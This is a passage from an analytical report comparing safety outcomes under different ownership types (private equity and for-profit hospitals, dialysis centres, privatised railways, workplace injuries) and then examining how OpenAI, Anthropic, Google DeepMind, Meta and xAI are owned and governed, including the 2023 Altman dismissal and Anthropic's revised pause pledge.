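In September 2025 Kannan, Song and others published a follow-up study on staffing. According to HealthDay (2025), a medical news service, the study compared about 1 million emergency department visits at 49 purchased hospitals with 6.2 million visits at 293 other hospitals, and also covered about 880,000 intensive care stays.

The American College of Emergency Physicians reports that the purchased hospitals cut spending on emergency and intensive care staff by 16–18% after the sales. Deaths in their emergency departments rose by about 13% relative to the comparison hospitals, or seven per 10,000 visits. If half of the million visits came after the sales, that is about 350 additional deaths. Medical Economics reports that emergency deaths fell at the comparison hospitals over the same period.

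Staffing also fell in intensive care, but Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports no significant difference in deaths there. Either the units coped with fewer staff, or they avoided deaths on their own wards by sending patients elsewhere, since transfers increased and stays became shorter. The emergency department figure might overstate the increase in deaths. If fewer staff meant that patients waited longer for a bed, some who would have died on a ward may have died in the emergency department.

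Even so, this is the best evidence that private equity purchases can lead to patient deaths, and staffing cuts are a plausible cause. Harvard Medical School, where Song works, says the cuts were also a likely reason for the rise in falls and infections.

The effect of private equity ownership varies across medicine. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no meaningful change in hospital admissions and slightly fewer emergency visits after firms bought primary care practices. Primary care patients seldom depend on staff to monitor them overnight, so having fewer staff may harm them less.

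### Older comparisons of for-profit and nonprofit care

Researchers were comparing ordinary for-profit providers with nonprofits long before private equity became a major hospital owner. *Comparison of Mortality Between Private For-Profit and Private Not-For-Profit Hemodialysis Centers*, by Devereaux, Schünemann and colleagues, reviewed eight American studies in 2002 of dialysis centres, which clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. For-profit companies ran about three-quarters of these centres, and Medicare paid for most of the care under either type of owner.

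Six of the eight studies found significantly more deaths at for-profit centres. Combining the four studies that overlapped least gave a relative risk of 1.08 (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.13). About 20–25% of these patients die each year, so if ownership caused the whole 8% increase in risk, it led to 2,500 early deaths a year at for-profit centres (plausible range 1,200 to 4,000).

Only one study in this pooled estimate favoured for-profits. It compared independent for-profit dialysis centres with nonprofit centres inside hospitals, which may treat sicker patients. Without that study, the relative risk was 1.09 and the remaining three studies had similar results. In a newer pooled estimate from nine studies, the odds of death were also higher at for-profit dialysis centres, by 7%.

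Devereaux's team found a much smaller difference for hospitals. Earlier in 2002 they had pooled 14 sets of results for adult patients and put the relative risk of death at for-profit hospitals, compared with nonprofit ones, at 1.02 (1.003 to 1.038). If 9% of patients at a nonprofit hospital die, about 9.2% would die at a for-profit one. An error of 0.2 percentage points in adjusting for how ill the patients were would be enough to remove that difference. The team argued that such errors probably favoured the for-profits, because adjusting for severity had generally made nonprofits look better.

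The hospital review blamed investors who expect a return of 10–15%. The economist Brian Ferguson disputed this in *A Comment on the Devereaux et al. Meta-Analysis of Mortality* (2002), which he wrote for a Canadian Senate committee considering for-profit care. He replied that for-profit hospitals' profit margins averaged only about 5%, a percentage point or two above those of nonprofits. But a margin is a share of revenue, not a return on investment. A hospital that earns $5 million on $100 million of revenue has a 5% margin, but earns a 12.5% return for shareholders who invested $40 million.

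Ferguson argues more persuasively that the two kinds of hospital are similar. Nonprofits borrow heavily by selling bonds, and they must pay bondholders even in a bad year, when a for-profit hospital could skip its dividend. He cites research by Mark Duggan on a Californian programme that paid hospitals extra for treating certain uninsured patients. For-profit and nonprofit hospitals alike took more of those patients, and both put most of the extra money into financial assets instead of better care for the poor. This is a problem for the theory that nonprofits can be trusted because they have no shareholders to pay.

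Ferguson also objects that the review left out studies in which more profitable hospitals had fewer deaths. Those studies didn't separate for-profit from nonprofit hospitals, so they couldn't have helped compare the two. They do suggest that a hospital needs money to be safe, much as the American railways did.

Pooling has another weakness here, because the studies in the hospital review used many of the same hospitals repeatedly. Together they covered 26,000 hospitals, several times as many as the United States has. Eggleston, Shen and colleagues (2008), in *Hospital ownership and quality of care*, examined 31 studies and found that the combined result depended on which studies were included and how much they overlapped. In an earlier version, they attributed the disagreements mostly to differences in method. A 2% difference with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero is therefore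 weak evidence. The dialysis result is larger and more consistent.

### Nurses

*Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (McHugh, Lasater and colleagues, 2026) points to a much bigger gap. It compared 143 for-profit and 798 nonprofit hospitals in ten states in 2024. After adjustment, 30-day death rates at for-profit hospitals were 0.48 percentage points higher among surgical patients and 1.13 points higher among medical patients.

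McHugh and colleagues combined these records with a survey of 17,368 nurses. At for-profit hospitals, 71% of nurses said their staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. The researchers estimate that this difference accounts for 45% of the gap in surgical deaths and 40% of the gap in medical deaths. The for-profit hospitals had an average operating margin of 6.9%, compared with −1.8% at the nonprofits, so the for-profits weren't short of money.

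These percentages are rough, because the survey measured nurses' opinions of their workload and had only about nine respondents per for-profit hospital. A moderately strong unmeasured influence on both staffing and deaths, such as poor management, could also account for the whole estimated effect of staffing. But two of the studies in the older hospital review also support a role for staffing. After adjustment for staffing, the additional risk at for-profits fell from 6% to 4% in one study and from 3% to 1% in the other.

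Dialysis researchers suspect a similar cause. Holger Schünemann, one of the reviewers, cited studies in which for-profit centres employed fewer and less skilled staff or gave shorter treatments (University at Buffalo, 2002). ProPublica reported a later comparison of dialysis chains in which the nonprofit chain's patients had a lower risk of death and the chain had more nurses relative to unlicensed technicians.

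Not all the staffing data are consistent. Ferguson cites a study by Tami Mark of about 3,800 private hospitals, in which for-profits had more registered nurses per patient than nonprofits in six of seven years around 1990. For-profit hospitals may have changed since then, or nurses per patient may be a poor measure of whether a hospital has enough nurses for its patients' needs.

### Hospitals that became for-profit

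If for-profit ownership itself causes more deaths, deaths should rise when a nonprofit hospital becomes for-profit. Joynt, Orav and Jha tested this in 2014 by comparing converted hospitals with others before and after the change. Joynt and colleagues found limited changes in mortality, according to McHugh and colleagues.

In 2001, Frank Sloan and colleagues compared for-profit and nonprofit hospitals using an instrumental variable, which is something that affects which hospital a patient goes to but not how ill the patient is. Distance from home is a common choice. They also found small or no differences between the two types of hospital.

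These results seriously challenge the larger gap that McHugh and colleagues found. McHugh's team replies that the gap probably reflects long-standing differences in how hospitals organise their work, which a study of conversions isn't designed to detect. That may be true, but if those differences persist after a change of owner, ownership isn't what maintains them. A better defence is that hospitals change their habits slowly. Devereaux's team excluded conversion studies from its hospital review partly because it was uncertain how long a new owner takes to change a hospital.

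### Is private equity different from other for-profit owners?

The conversion and private equity studies measured different outcomes, which may explain why ordinary for-profit ownership looks fairly harmless and private equity looks dangerous. The two kinds of sale look alike on the most comparable outcome, since Kannan and colleagues also found no significant change in 30-day deaths after private equity purchases. The clear harm after those purchases was in falls, infections and emergency deaths. To find out whether private equity is worse, researchers would have to count those events after ordinary conversions.

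There are still good reasons to expect a difference. Suppose a private equity firm buys a hospital for $100 million, using $30 million from its investors and $70 million in loans that the hospital must repay. At 8% interest, the hospital owes $5.6 million a year before it pays for any improvements. If the firm then cuts $1 million a year from nursing and sells after five years, it saves $5 million, and a buyer who pays eight times annual profit will pay $8 million more for the hospital. The $13 million gain is more than 40% of what the investors put in.

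An owner planning to keep the hospital would save the same $1 million a year, but would also suffer from a worse reputation and the loss of nurses. The private equity firm can sell before most of that happens. If lawsuits ruin the hospital, its investors will usually lose no more than their $30 million, as in the judgment-proof argument.

This explanation fits the evidence, but only the staffing cuts have direct support. HealthDay reports that the researchers blamed pressure to reduce debt and increase profits. However, the studies didn't compare high-debt purchases with low-debt ones, or quick resales with long holdings. The gap in nurse staffing between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals also suggests that private equity firms may be an extreme case of what other for-profit owners do.

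A new owner can also make a hospital safer. In *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke*, Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg (2026) compared 125 German hospitals that changed hands with 821 that didn't. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell by 1.24 percentage points after a sale, compared with an overall average of about 12.8%. The hospitals became more likely to run the specialised laboratories that open blocked arteries, and for about a year they had more nurses. German hospitals receive fixed prices, so a buyer can't charge more. The study didn't separate private equity firms from other buyers.

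Little of this evidence covers government-owned hospitals. Devereaux's reviews and the study by McHugh and colleagues all excluded them, so the results can't show whether a government would run a hospital more safely than a nonprofit.

### Frequent harms and rare disasters

The hospital results seem to contradict the evidence from the American reactor sales, where market incentives probably did no harm to safety. One likely reason is that a reactor stops earning money when something goes wrong, while a hospital stays open when a patient catches an infection. A hospital's owner saves much more by employing fewer nurses than it loses from one more patient fall. The profit motive can therefore improve maintenance at a power plant but reduce staffing on a ward.

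Hospital harms also usually affect one patient at a time, and staff see enough infections each year to learn what prevents them. A company that cuts its safety engineers at a nuclear plant may see no effect for decades, so it could make much deeper cuts before anyone notices. But a nuclear disaster could destroy the company, which gives its owner a reason for care that a hospital owner lacks. These differences have opposite effects on risk, so the 25% increase in hospital-acquired conditions can't be used to estimate how much a similar owner would raise the risk of a catastrophe.

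## What reviews of many studies can and cannot detect

A systematic review sets rules for which studies count and then searches for all of them, which prevents reviewers from picking only the cases that suit their argument. Two reviews from 2006 and 2007 examined whether accidents increased after governments sold industries or opened them to competition. Neither found clear evidence of an increase, but most of the studies they covered were too small or too narrow to rule one out.

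### Two reviews that found no clear harm

In *Profits before people?*, Egan, Petticrew and colleagues (2007) looked for studies of privatisation and health in any developed country since 1945, in any language. According to the OECD review, they started with 13,532 potentially relevant studies. Only 11 met their standards, ten from Britain and one from Portugal. These covered buses, railways, mines, water, gas and several other industries. Outside transport, nearly all measured the health of employees, though one exception counted gas explosions.

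Egan and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and found no robust evidence that privatisation increased injuries among workers or customers. The best of the studies found more stress-related illness among employees after a privatisation that cut jobs. Egan and colleagues concluded that much of the debate had taken place "in an empirical void".

Elvik's review of transport deregulation used 25 studies, 18 of them American. Eleven covered roads, ten covered aviation, two covered railways, and two covered traffic moving between kinds of transport. He combined their estimates in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to more precise results. Airline deregulation had no apparent effect on safety, and the change in road safety was not statistically significant. Rail safety improved, though Elvik warned that deregulation might not be the cause.

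Elvik's review of deregulation is better evidence about competition than about ownership, because an industry can be deregulated without changing owners. America's main railways, for example, were private before and after Congress deregulated their prices.

The two reviews are not fully independent. An early version of Evans's study of British rail privatisation was the only railway study in Egan's review and one of only two in Elvik's. Evans also wrote one of the three bus studies in Egan's review, as well as the OECD review that summarises both reviews. Much of the agreement about railways therefore comes from the same British data.

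Governments also usually kept their safety rules or made them stricter. Britain gave its vehicle inspectors more resources before it deregulated buses in 1986, and it left its bus safety rules unchanged. The United States tightened its standards for trucks. The favourable results therefore can't show what would happen if a government sold an industry and cut inspections at the same time.

Later reviews are less reassuring. *Going upstream*, a review of reviews about economic policy and health, rates Egan's review as low quality and calls its evidence inconsistent on outcomes other than psychological wellbeing. *The effect of health-care privatisation on the quality of care* reports that hospitals that switched from public to private ownership tended to make higher profits than those that stayed public, mainly by selecting patients and cutting staff. It also reports that wider increases in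 privatisation often coincided with worse health. This review too found very few studies, but it covers the switch from government ownership, which most American hospital research leaves out.

### Did privatisation cause Britain's disasters?

The most direct challenge to Egan's conclusion is Beck and Watterson's *Privatization and Multi-Fatality Disasters* (2022). They used an international database to count every British technological disaster that killed at least ten people, rather than reviewing studies of single industries. They then compared 1979 to 1997, when Conservative governments sold many state industries, with the periods before and after.

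| Period | Disasters | Disasters per year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1978 | 10 | 1.11 | 401 |
| 1979–1997 | 27 | 1.42 | 943 |
| 1998–2007 | 4 | 0.40 | 69 |

Beck and Watterson's figures give only weak support to their conclusion that privatisation led to more disasters and more deaths. The increase in British disasters from 1970–1978 to 1979–1997 could easily be chance (p = 0.62), and France had almost the same rate as Britain in the later period (1.37 a year) without a comparable wave of sales. Britain's number of disasters in 1979–1997 was significantly higher in only two comparisons. One was with Germany, which had 12 in the same years, but that difference is no longer significant without air accidents. The other was with Britain after 1997, when most of the companies the government had sold were still private.

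The significance test for the death tolls treats each death as a separate event, although one accident can kill more than a hundred people. Several of the differences are highly significant, but they are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. The sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987 and the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 killed 360 people between them, and neither involved a privatised company. The Clapham Junction collision, which Beck and Watterson also list, happened under state-owned British Rail.

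One argument is that a political climate of privatisation and deregulation can weaken safety well beyond the companies a government sells. That is possible, but weaker regulation would then be as much the cause as ownership.

Beck and Watterson's data also can't rule out that privatisation increased the rate of disasters. At the earlier rate, Britain would have had about 21 disasters in 1979–1997, and an increase would have been statistically significant only if there had been more than 40. Beck and Watterson acknowledge that their test may have low power.

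### How large an increase could go unnoticed?

Fatal train accidents in Britain have the same problem. There were nine in the ten years after 1994, compared with about 10.8 if British Rail's trend had continued.

Even if the true risk had stayed on the old trend, the count would have varied by chance. If accidents are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. With an average of 10.8, the chance of 16 or more accidents is 8.2%, and the chance of 17 or more is 4.9%. A researcher who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would therefore need to see at least 17 accidents before concluding that the railway had become more dangerous.

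The table gives the chance of reaching 17 if the true risk really had increased.

| True risk compared with the old trend | Average number of accidents in ten years | Chance of 17 or more |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10.8 | 5% |
| 25% higher | 13.5 | 20% |
| 50% higher | 16.2 | 45% |
| 88% higher | 20.3 | 80% |
| Twice as high | 21.6 | 87% |

Researchers usually want a study to have at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect. This study would have that chance only if the risk almost doubled. It would be more likely to miss a 50% increase than to detect it, even though such an increase would mean about five extra fatal accidents and, at the long-run average of four deaths each, about 22 extra deaths.

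This calculation overstates the chance of detecting an increase because it treats the expected 10.8 accidents as a known number, but Evans estimated it from the earlier trend. Including that uncertainty, the difference between the actual and expected counts has a standard error of 5.0, which raises the threshold to about 19 accidents (10.8 + 1.645 × 5.0). The true risk would have to be about 2.2 times the old trend to give an 80% chance of reaching that threshold.

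The 95% confidence interval for the difference between actual and expected accidents (−1.8 ± 1.96 × 5.0) runs from about 12 fewer than expected to eight more. The risk of a fatal train accident therefore probably didn't double after privatisation, but it could have risen by half.

Combining studies can help. If the expected number of accidents were known exactly, it would need to be about 107 for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% increase. Ten railways like Britain's would together be expected to have about that many accidents in ten years.

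But the studies have to be similar enough to combine, and the 11 in Egan's review were very different. A reviewer who can't combine results may end up counting how many are significant, which can hide a real effect. If privatisation raised the risk by 25% on all ten railways and researchers studied each one separately, on average only two of the ten studies would find a significant increase, and the reviewer would probably call the evidence inconsistent.

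### Private equity and injuries at work

Another way to get more data is to count minor injuries. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied private equity buyouts of publicly traded American companies between 1997 and 2007. They compared injuries at the companies' worksites with those at sites of similar size in the same industry, from four years before each buyout to four years after.

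Before the purchases, the sites had 6.7 injuries a year per 100 employees. Afterwards the rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00, or 11–15%, relative to the comparison sites. For an average site, with 448 employees, that meant about three or four fewer injuries a year. The improvement appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. Injuries serious enough to require time off, lighter duties or a different job fell by 7–13%.

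Companies keep their own injury records, so under-reporting could explain the apparent improvement. But government inspectors who arrived unannounced were also 9–12% less likely to find a violation and 22–29% less likely to find a serious one. This makes a real improvement more likely.

The result seems to contradict the increase in patient falls and infections after private equity firms bought hospitals. One reason for the difference may be that an employer can lose production and face a lawsuit and a fine when a worker is injured, while a hospital loses little from one more infection. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners had monitored operations more closely, sometimes including safety.

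A planned resale may also encourage safety when buyers can see the results. Companies whose injuries fell more were more likely to return to the stock market, usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell. A hospital's next buyer may find the quality of care much harder to judge.

Debt may still be a danger, because injuries fell less after purchases that left a company with more debt, although that estimate is imprecise. Cohn and colleagues found no clear pattern after purchases of privately held companies. All these purchases replaced one group of profit-seeking owners with another, so they can't show whether government owners are safer.

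The injury records also provide little information about disasters. Most workplace injuries in the United States are sprains, bruises, cuts and similar injuries, usually from falls, overexertion or contact with objects. A company could prevent many of them without reducing the chance of an explosion.

### Do minor events predict major ones?

Many safety managers have believed that minor and major accidents rise and fall together. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. If these proportions stayed fixed, halving the minor accidents would also halve the major ones. But the proportions can change when a company prevents one type of accident and neglects another.

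Suppose a plant has ten precursor events a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a disaster. The yearly risk of a disaster is about 0.1%. A new owner improves routine maintenance, which halves precursors to five a year, but spends less on testing backup equipment. Each precursor now has a 1 in 4,000 chance of becoming a disaster, so the yearly risk rises to about 0.125%. Anyone counting only precursors would see a 50% improvement, even though the risk of a disaster had risen by 25%.

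The same thing could happen after a reactor sale, and Hausman's measures wouldn't reveal it.

British railways provide some evidence that rates of less serious and fatal accidents can move together. Under British Rail, serious train accidents per train-kilometre, most of them non-fatal, fell by 4.3% a year, and fatal train accidents per train-kilometre fell by 5.0% a year. After 1994, serious accidents were 20% below their expected level and fatal accidents were 17% below theirs. Both kinds are mainly collisions and derailments, so the same improvements in signals and track should reduce both.

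The link is much weaker between different kinds of accident. Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles fell by only 1.5% a year under British Rail, less than a third as fast as fatal train accidents. Better signalling between trains does little to stop a motorist from crossing the line in front of a train. Only three train accidents killed more than 30 people between 1967 and 2003, too few to show whether the worst accidents followed the same trend as the others.

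### The Texas City refinery

BP's refinery at Texas City is the best-known case in which good injury figures were falsely reassuring. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting part of the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. Many of the dead were contractors in temporary offices nearby.

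The refinery's injury rate had looked good before the explosion. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates at its American refineries for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic leaks. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the accident, also blamed years of cost-cutting by BP and by Amoco, the refinery's previous owner. Both companies were investor-owned, so we can't conclude from this case that a government would have done better. But the case resembles the situation described in the incomplete-contracts argument, where an owner saves money in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

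According to the refinery's own records, the liquid level or pressure had risen too high in most of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, but BP hadn't investigated these events as near misses. They were much better evidence of the danger than the injury rate, because they involved the same equipment and the same mistake.

We can't tell from one disaster how often injury rates are misleading, since many refineries with low injury rates never explode. But the disaster suggests which records to compare when a dangerous plant changes owners. The OECD review lists several that the safety researcher Andrew Hale has proposed, including equipment failures, near misses and inspections of whether safety measures are in place and working. Railway operators already collect some of this information, but outside the United States they publish little of it.

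## How the leading AI developers are owned and controlled

The five leading American AI developers are all companies, or parts of companies, with outside shareholders. They differ in who can overrule the people in charge. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and founders with extra votes dominate Meta and the parent companies of Google DeepMind and xAI.

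| Developer | Who can remove directors | Who can stop a release | What outside shareholders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Managers, the board or the Foundation's safety committee | Refuse new money, but not appoint directors |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (four of seven seats) and the co-founders (three) | Managers or the board | Cast up to 49.9% of general votes |
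| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with about half the votes held by two founders | Managers or Alphabet's board | Vote, but rarely win against the founders |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | Managers or the board | Vote, but not outvote him |
| xAI | Elon Musk, with about 85% of the votes at its parent, SpaceX | Managers or SpaceX's board | Sell their shares, but hardly ever sue |

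### OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that makes ChatGPT. After a restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation held roughly 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, put the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

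OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the company and can order it to hold back a model. The Columbia investigators wanted NASA to have something similar, a technical authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. OpenAI's committee is less separate from the business. At the time of the restructuring, all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board.

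The Foundation also has money at stake. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost it $13 billion, more than half of the $25 billion it has promised for medical research and making society more resilient to AI. Its directors wouldn't lose that money personally, but they might reasonably feel that delaying a product takes funds away from sick people.

OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock market yet. The company submitted confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said it could be ready to list in 2027, according to Perez's *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* (2026).

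### Anthropic

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the amount it raised at about $117 billion after fees, including proceeds from a private sale to seven technology companies.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust elects and can remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders control the other three seats through a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Public investors therefore cannot outvote the co-founders on those matters.

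The founders' special share gives them no right to profits, but they also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, including some options. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, each holding was worth more than $21 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but a 10% fall in the share price would still reduce the part each plans to keep by about $430 million.

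The Trust's power is less secure than its four board seats suggest. It can replace directors but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). In October 2026 one of its seats was vacant, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes this arrangement and notes that the trust agreement isn't public. Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If he is right, people with a great deal of stock can override the financially disinterested trustees.

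Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no outside committee with explicit power to stop a release. Its board has a safety and risk committee of two directors the Trust elected, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. A board majority can tell managers to delay a release, so the Trust's influence depends on whom it appoints and what they are willing to do.

Shareholders in a listed Delaware public benefit corporation can sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose. They need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. But courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. People the company harms can't bring this kind of suit.

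### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have about half of Alphabet's votes because their shares carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has a similar arrangement at Meta. Neither company has a trust or foundation above its board. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

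xAI, which makes the Grok models, gave up its public purpose early. It became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023 and quietly dropped that status in May 2024, although it still claimed the status in court a year later, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. SpaceX launched its own share offering on 12 June 2026 and aimed to raise a record $75 billion, according to Scripps News' *Elon Musk on brink of becoming world’s first trillionaire* (2026).

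Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* calls it nearly impossible to fire Musk without his support. Texas law lets SpaceX block lawsuits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of the stock. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Mint expected, a 3% stake would be worth $45 billion, whereas a $2 million stake is enough to sue at Anthropic.

Founder control can help or harm safety. Musk or Zuckerberg could delay a model for a year without any shareholder being able to stop him, or release one against the advice of everyone in the company. The outcome depends on one person's judgement, and nobody can easily correct a mistake.

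### Why give control to people who don't profit?

The basic safety argument for the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic resembles Hansmann's argument for nonprofits. Trustees and nonprofit directors can't keep the money saved by skipping a precaution, so they should be less tempted to skip one.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described a related danger, which they call "amoral drift". Suppose a company's shares sell for $100 while it follows an expensive safety policy, and a bidder who plans to abandon the policy offers $110. A shareholder with a millionth of the votes gains $10 a share by accepting, and her decision will almost never determine whether the bid succeeds. So she sells even if she wants the policy to continue, and so do others like her. The directors can anticipate this and may abandon the policy themselves to keep their jobs.

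Drift can also happen without a bidder, because many directors believe the law requires them to maximise the share price. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse such an offer.

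Hart and Zingales suggest several defences, including shares with unequal votes and boards that shareholders can't replace. Anthropic uses both. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people, and identifies a threat from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who also have a large stake in future profits. A board can ignore a shareholder who wants faster releases, but it can't ignore these groups as easily, because the company needs researchers and computers to train its models.

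### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had undisputed legal authority over the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

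OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want Sam Altman back after the nonprofit's directors dismissed him. The company was about to let employees sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. The directors held no shares. Microsoft had even more influence than the employees because it was a major investor and supplied OpenAI's computing power, and its job offers made the employees' threat to leave credible.

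The crisis at OpenAI is strong evidence that staff can force a board with full legal control to back down, but weaker evidence that they will override a decision about safety. One former director said the board had acted to strengthen OpenAI's pursuit of its mission, but a law firm that later reviewed the events concluded that the CEO's dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety. The board also explained little at the time. Employees may have objected to losing a popular leader without a clear reason, and might have accepted a specific, well-explained delay to a dangerous model.

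Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* distinguishes two reasons why directors make bad decisions. Some have a conflict of interest, and others lack the knowledge to recognise a problem or deal with it. Removing directors' financial interests addresses only the conflict. Outsiders usually know less about the technology than the founders, so they may miss a danger or fail to persuade anyone that it exists. OpenAI's board in 2023 had the independence it needed, but it hadn't prepared staff or investors for its decision.

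### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI originally limited what its investors could earn. Some could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit that controlled the business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Its leaders said they needed the change to attract more investment.

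Opponents of OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company published a letter, *Not for Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. The signatories, who included three Nobel laureates, argued that the plan would remove most of the safeguards that OpenAI had called important to its charitable purpose. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

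The two attorneys general then allowed a revised restructuring on several conditions. In safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, and the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

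This is the best evidence that an unusual structure can constrain a developer. The attorneys general could intervene because OpenAI had started as a charity, and a state can enforce a charity's purpose. Nobody could have used that power against Meta. Investors still got much of what they wanted, because the limits on their profits disappeared. OpenAI's own board had been prepared to give up control, which suggests that an outside enforcer protects a formal mission better than an organisation's board does.

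Anthropic's Trust has no equivalent enforcer. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and sufficiently large groups of its shareholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that shareholders might sue trustees who damage the business, but would have little reason to sue trustees who allow something profitable but unsafe.

Weiss doubts that losing the profit limits mattered much. Companies such as Microsoft invest partly to get early access to technology or to sell computing power, and a limit on their shares' returns doesn't affect those benefits. He also thinks limited returns make investors more cautious financially and less willing to give up income now for later gains, including those from stricter safety standards. This argument seems weaker than the first, because the same investors would have less to gain from rushing out a risky product.

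### Can suppliers override Anthropic's mission?

Anthropic has limited its largest suppliers to shares that can't vote on general matters. Zinner puts Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. But both companies also supply computing power, and suppliers' contracts set out when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautions that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

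Some AI developers' suppliers are also their rivals. Google owns part of Anthropic and also competes with it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month under a three-year agreement, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*. That comes to $45 billion over the full term.

These contracts make a long pause expensive. Anthropic has commitments of about $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and must pay $70.7 billion of that in the year starting in October 2026. Its revenue in the previous quarter was $16.8 billion, a yearly rate of $67.2 billion. If Anthropic withdrew a major model and lost half its revenue, it would still owe its suppliers the full amount.

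In the short run, though, Anthropic could afford it. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion, and the listing added about $117 billion. That would pay more than three years of bills at the current rate, not counting salaries and other costs. But Anthropic's long-term commitments are several times its cash, and if it spends this money and needs more, the suppliers' influence should grow.

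Companies may find it harder to resist pressure from employees than from suppliers. Researchers can leave at short notice, and competitors want to hire them. Many of Anthropic's staff presumably chose it because they cared about safety, so they might threaten to leave over a reckless release rather than a delayed one. The superstakeholder argument depends on people with shares mostly acting on their financial interest. That was plausible at OpenAI in 2023, but it needn't be true of every company or decision.

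### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities in its models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

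The case for the change is that a careful developer may make things worse by stopping alone. Suppose two companies are equally likely to be first to build a dangerous system. The careful one would have a 2% chance of causing a disaster with it, and the careless one 6%, so the overall risk is 4%. If the careful company stops, the other is certain to be first and the risk rises to 6%. But if the pause leads the other company to take precautions that cut its risk to 3%, the overall risk falls from 4% to 3%. The argument therefore depends on how competitors would react, which nobody knows, and the people at Anthropic making that guess also stood to gain financially from carrying on.

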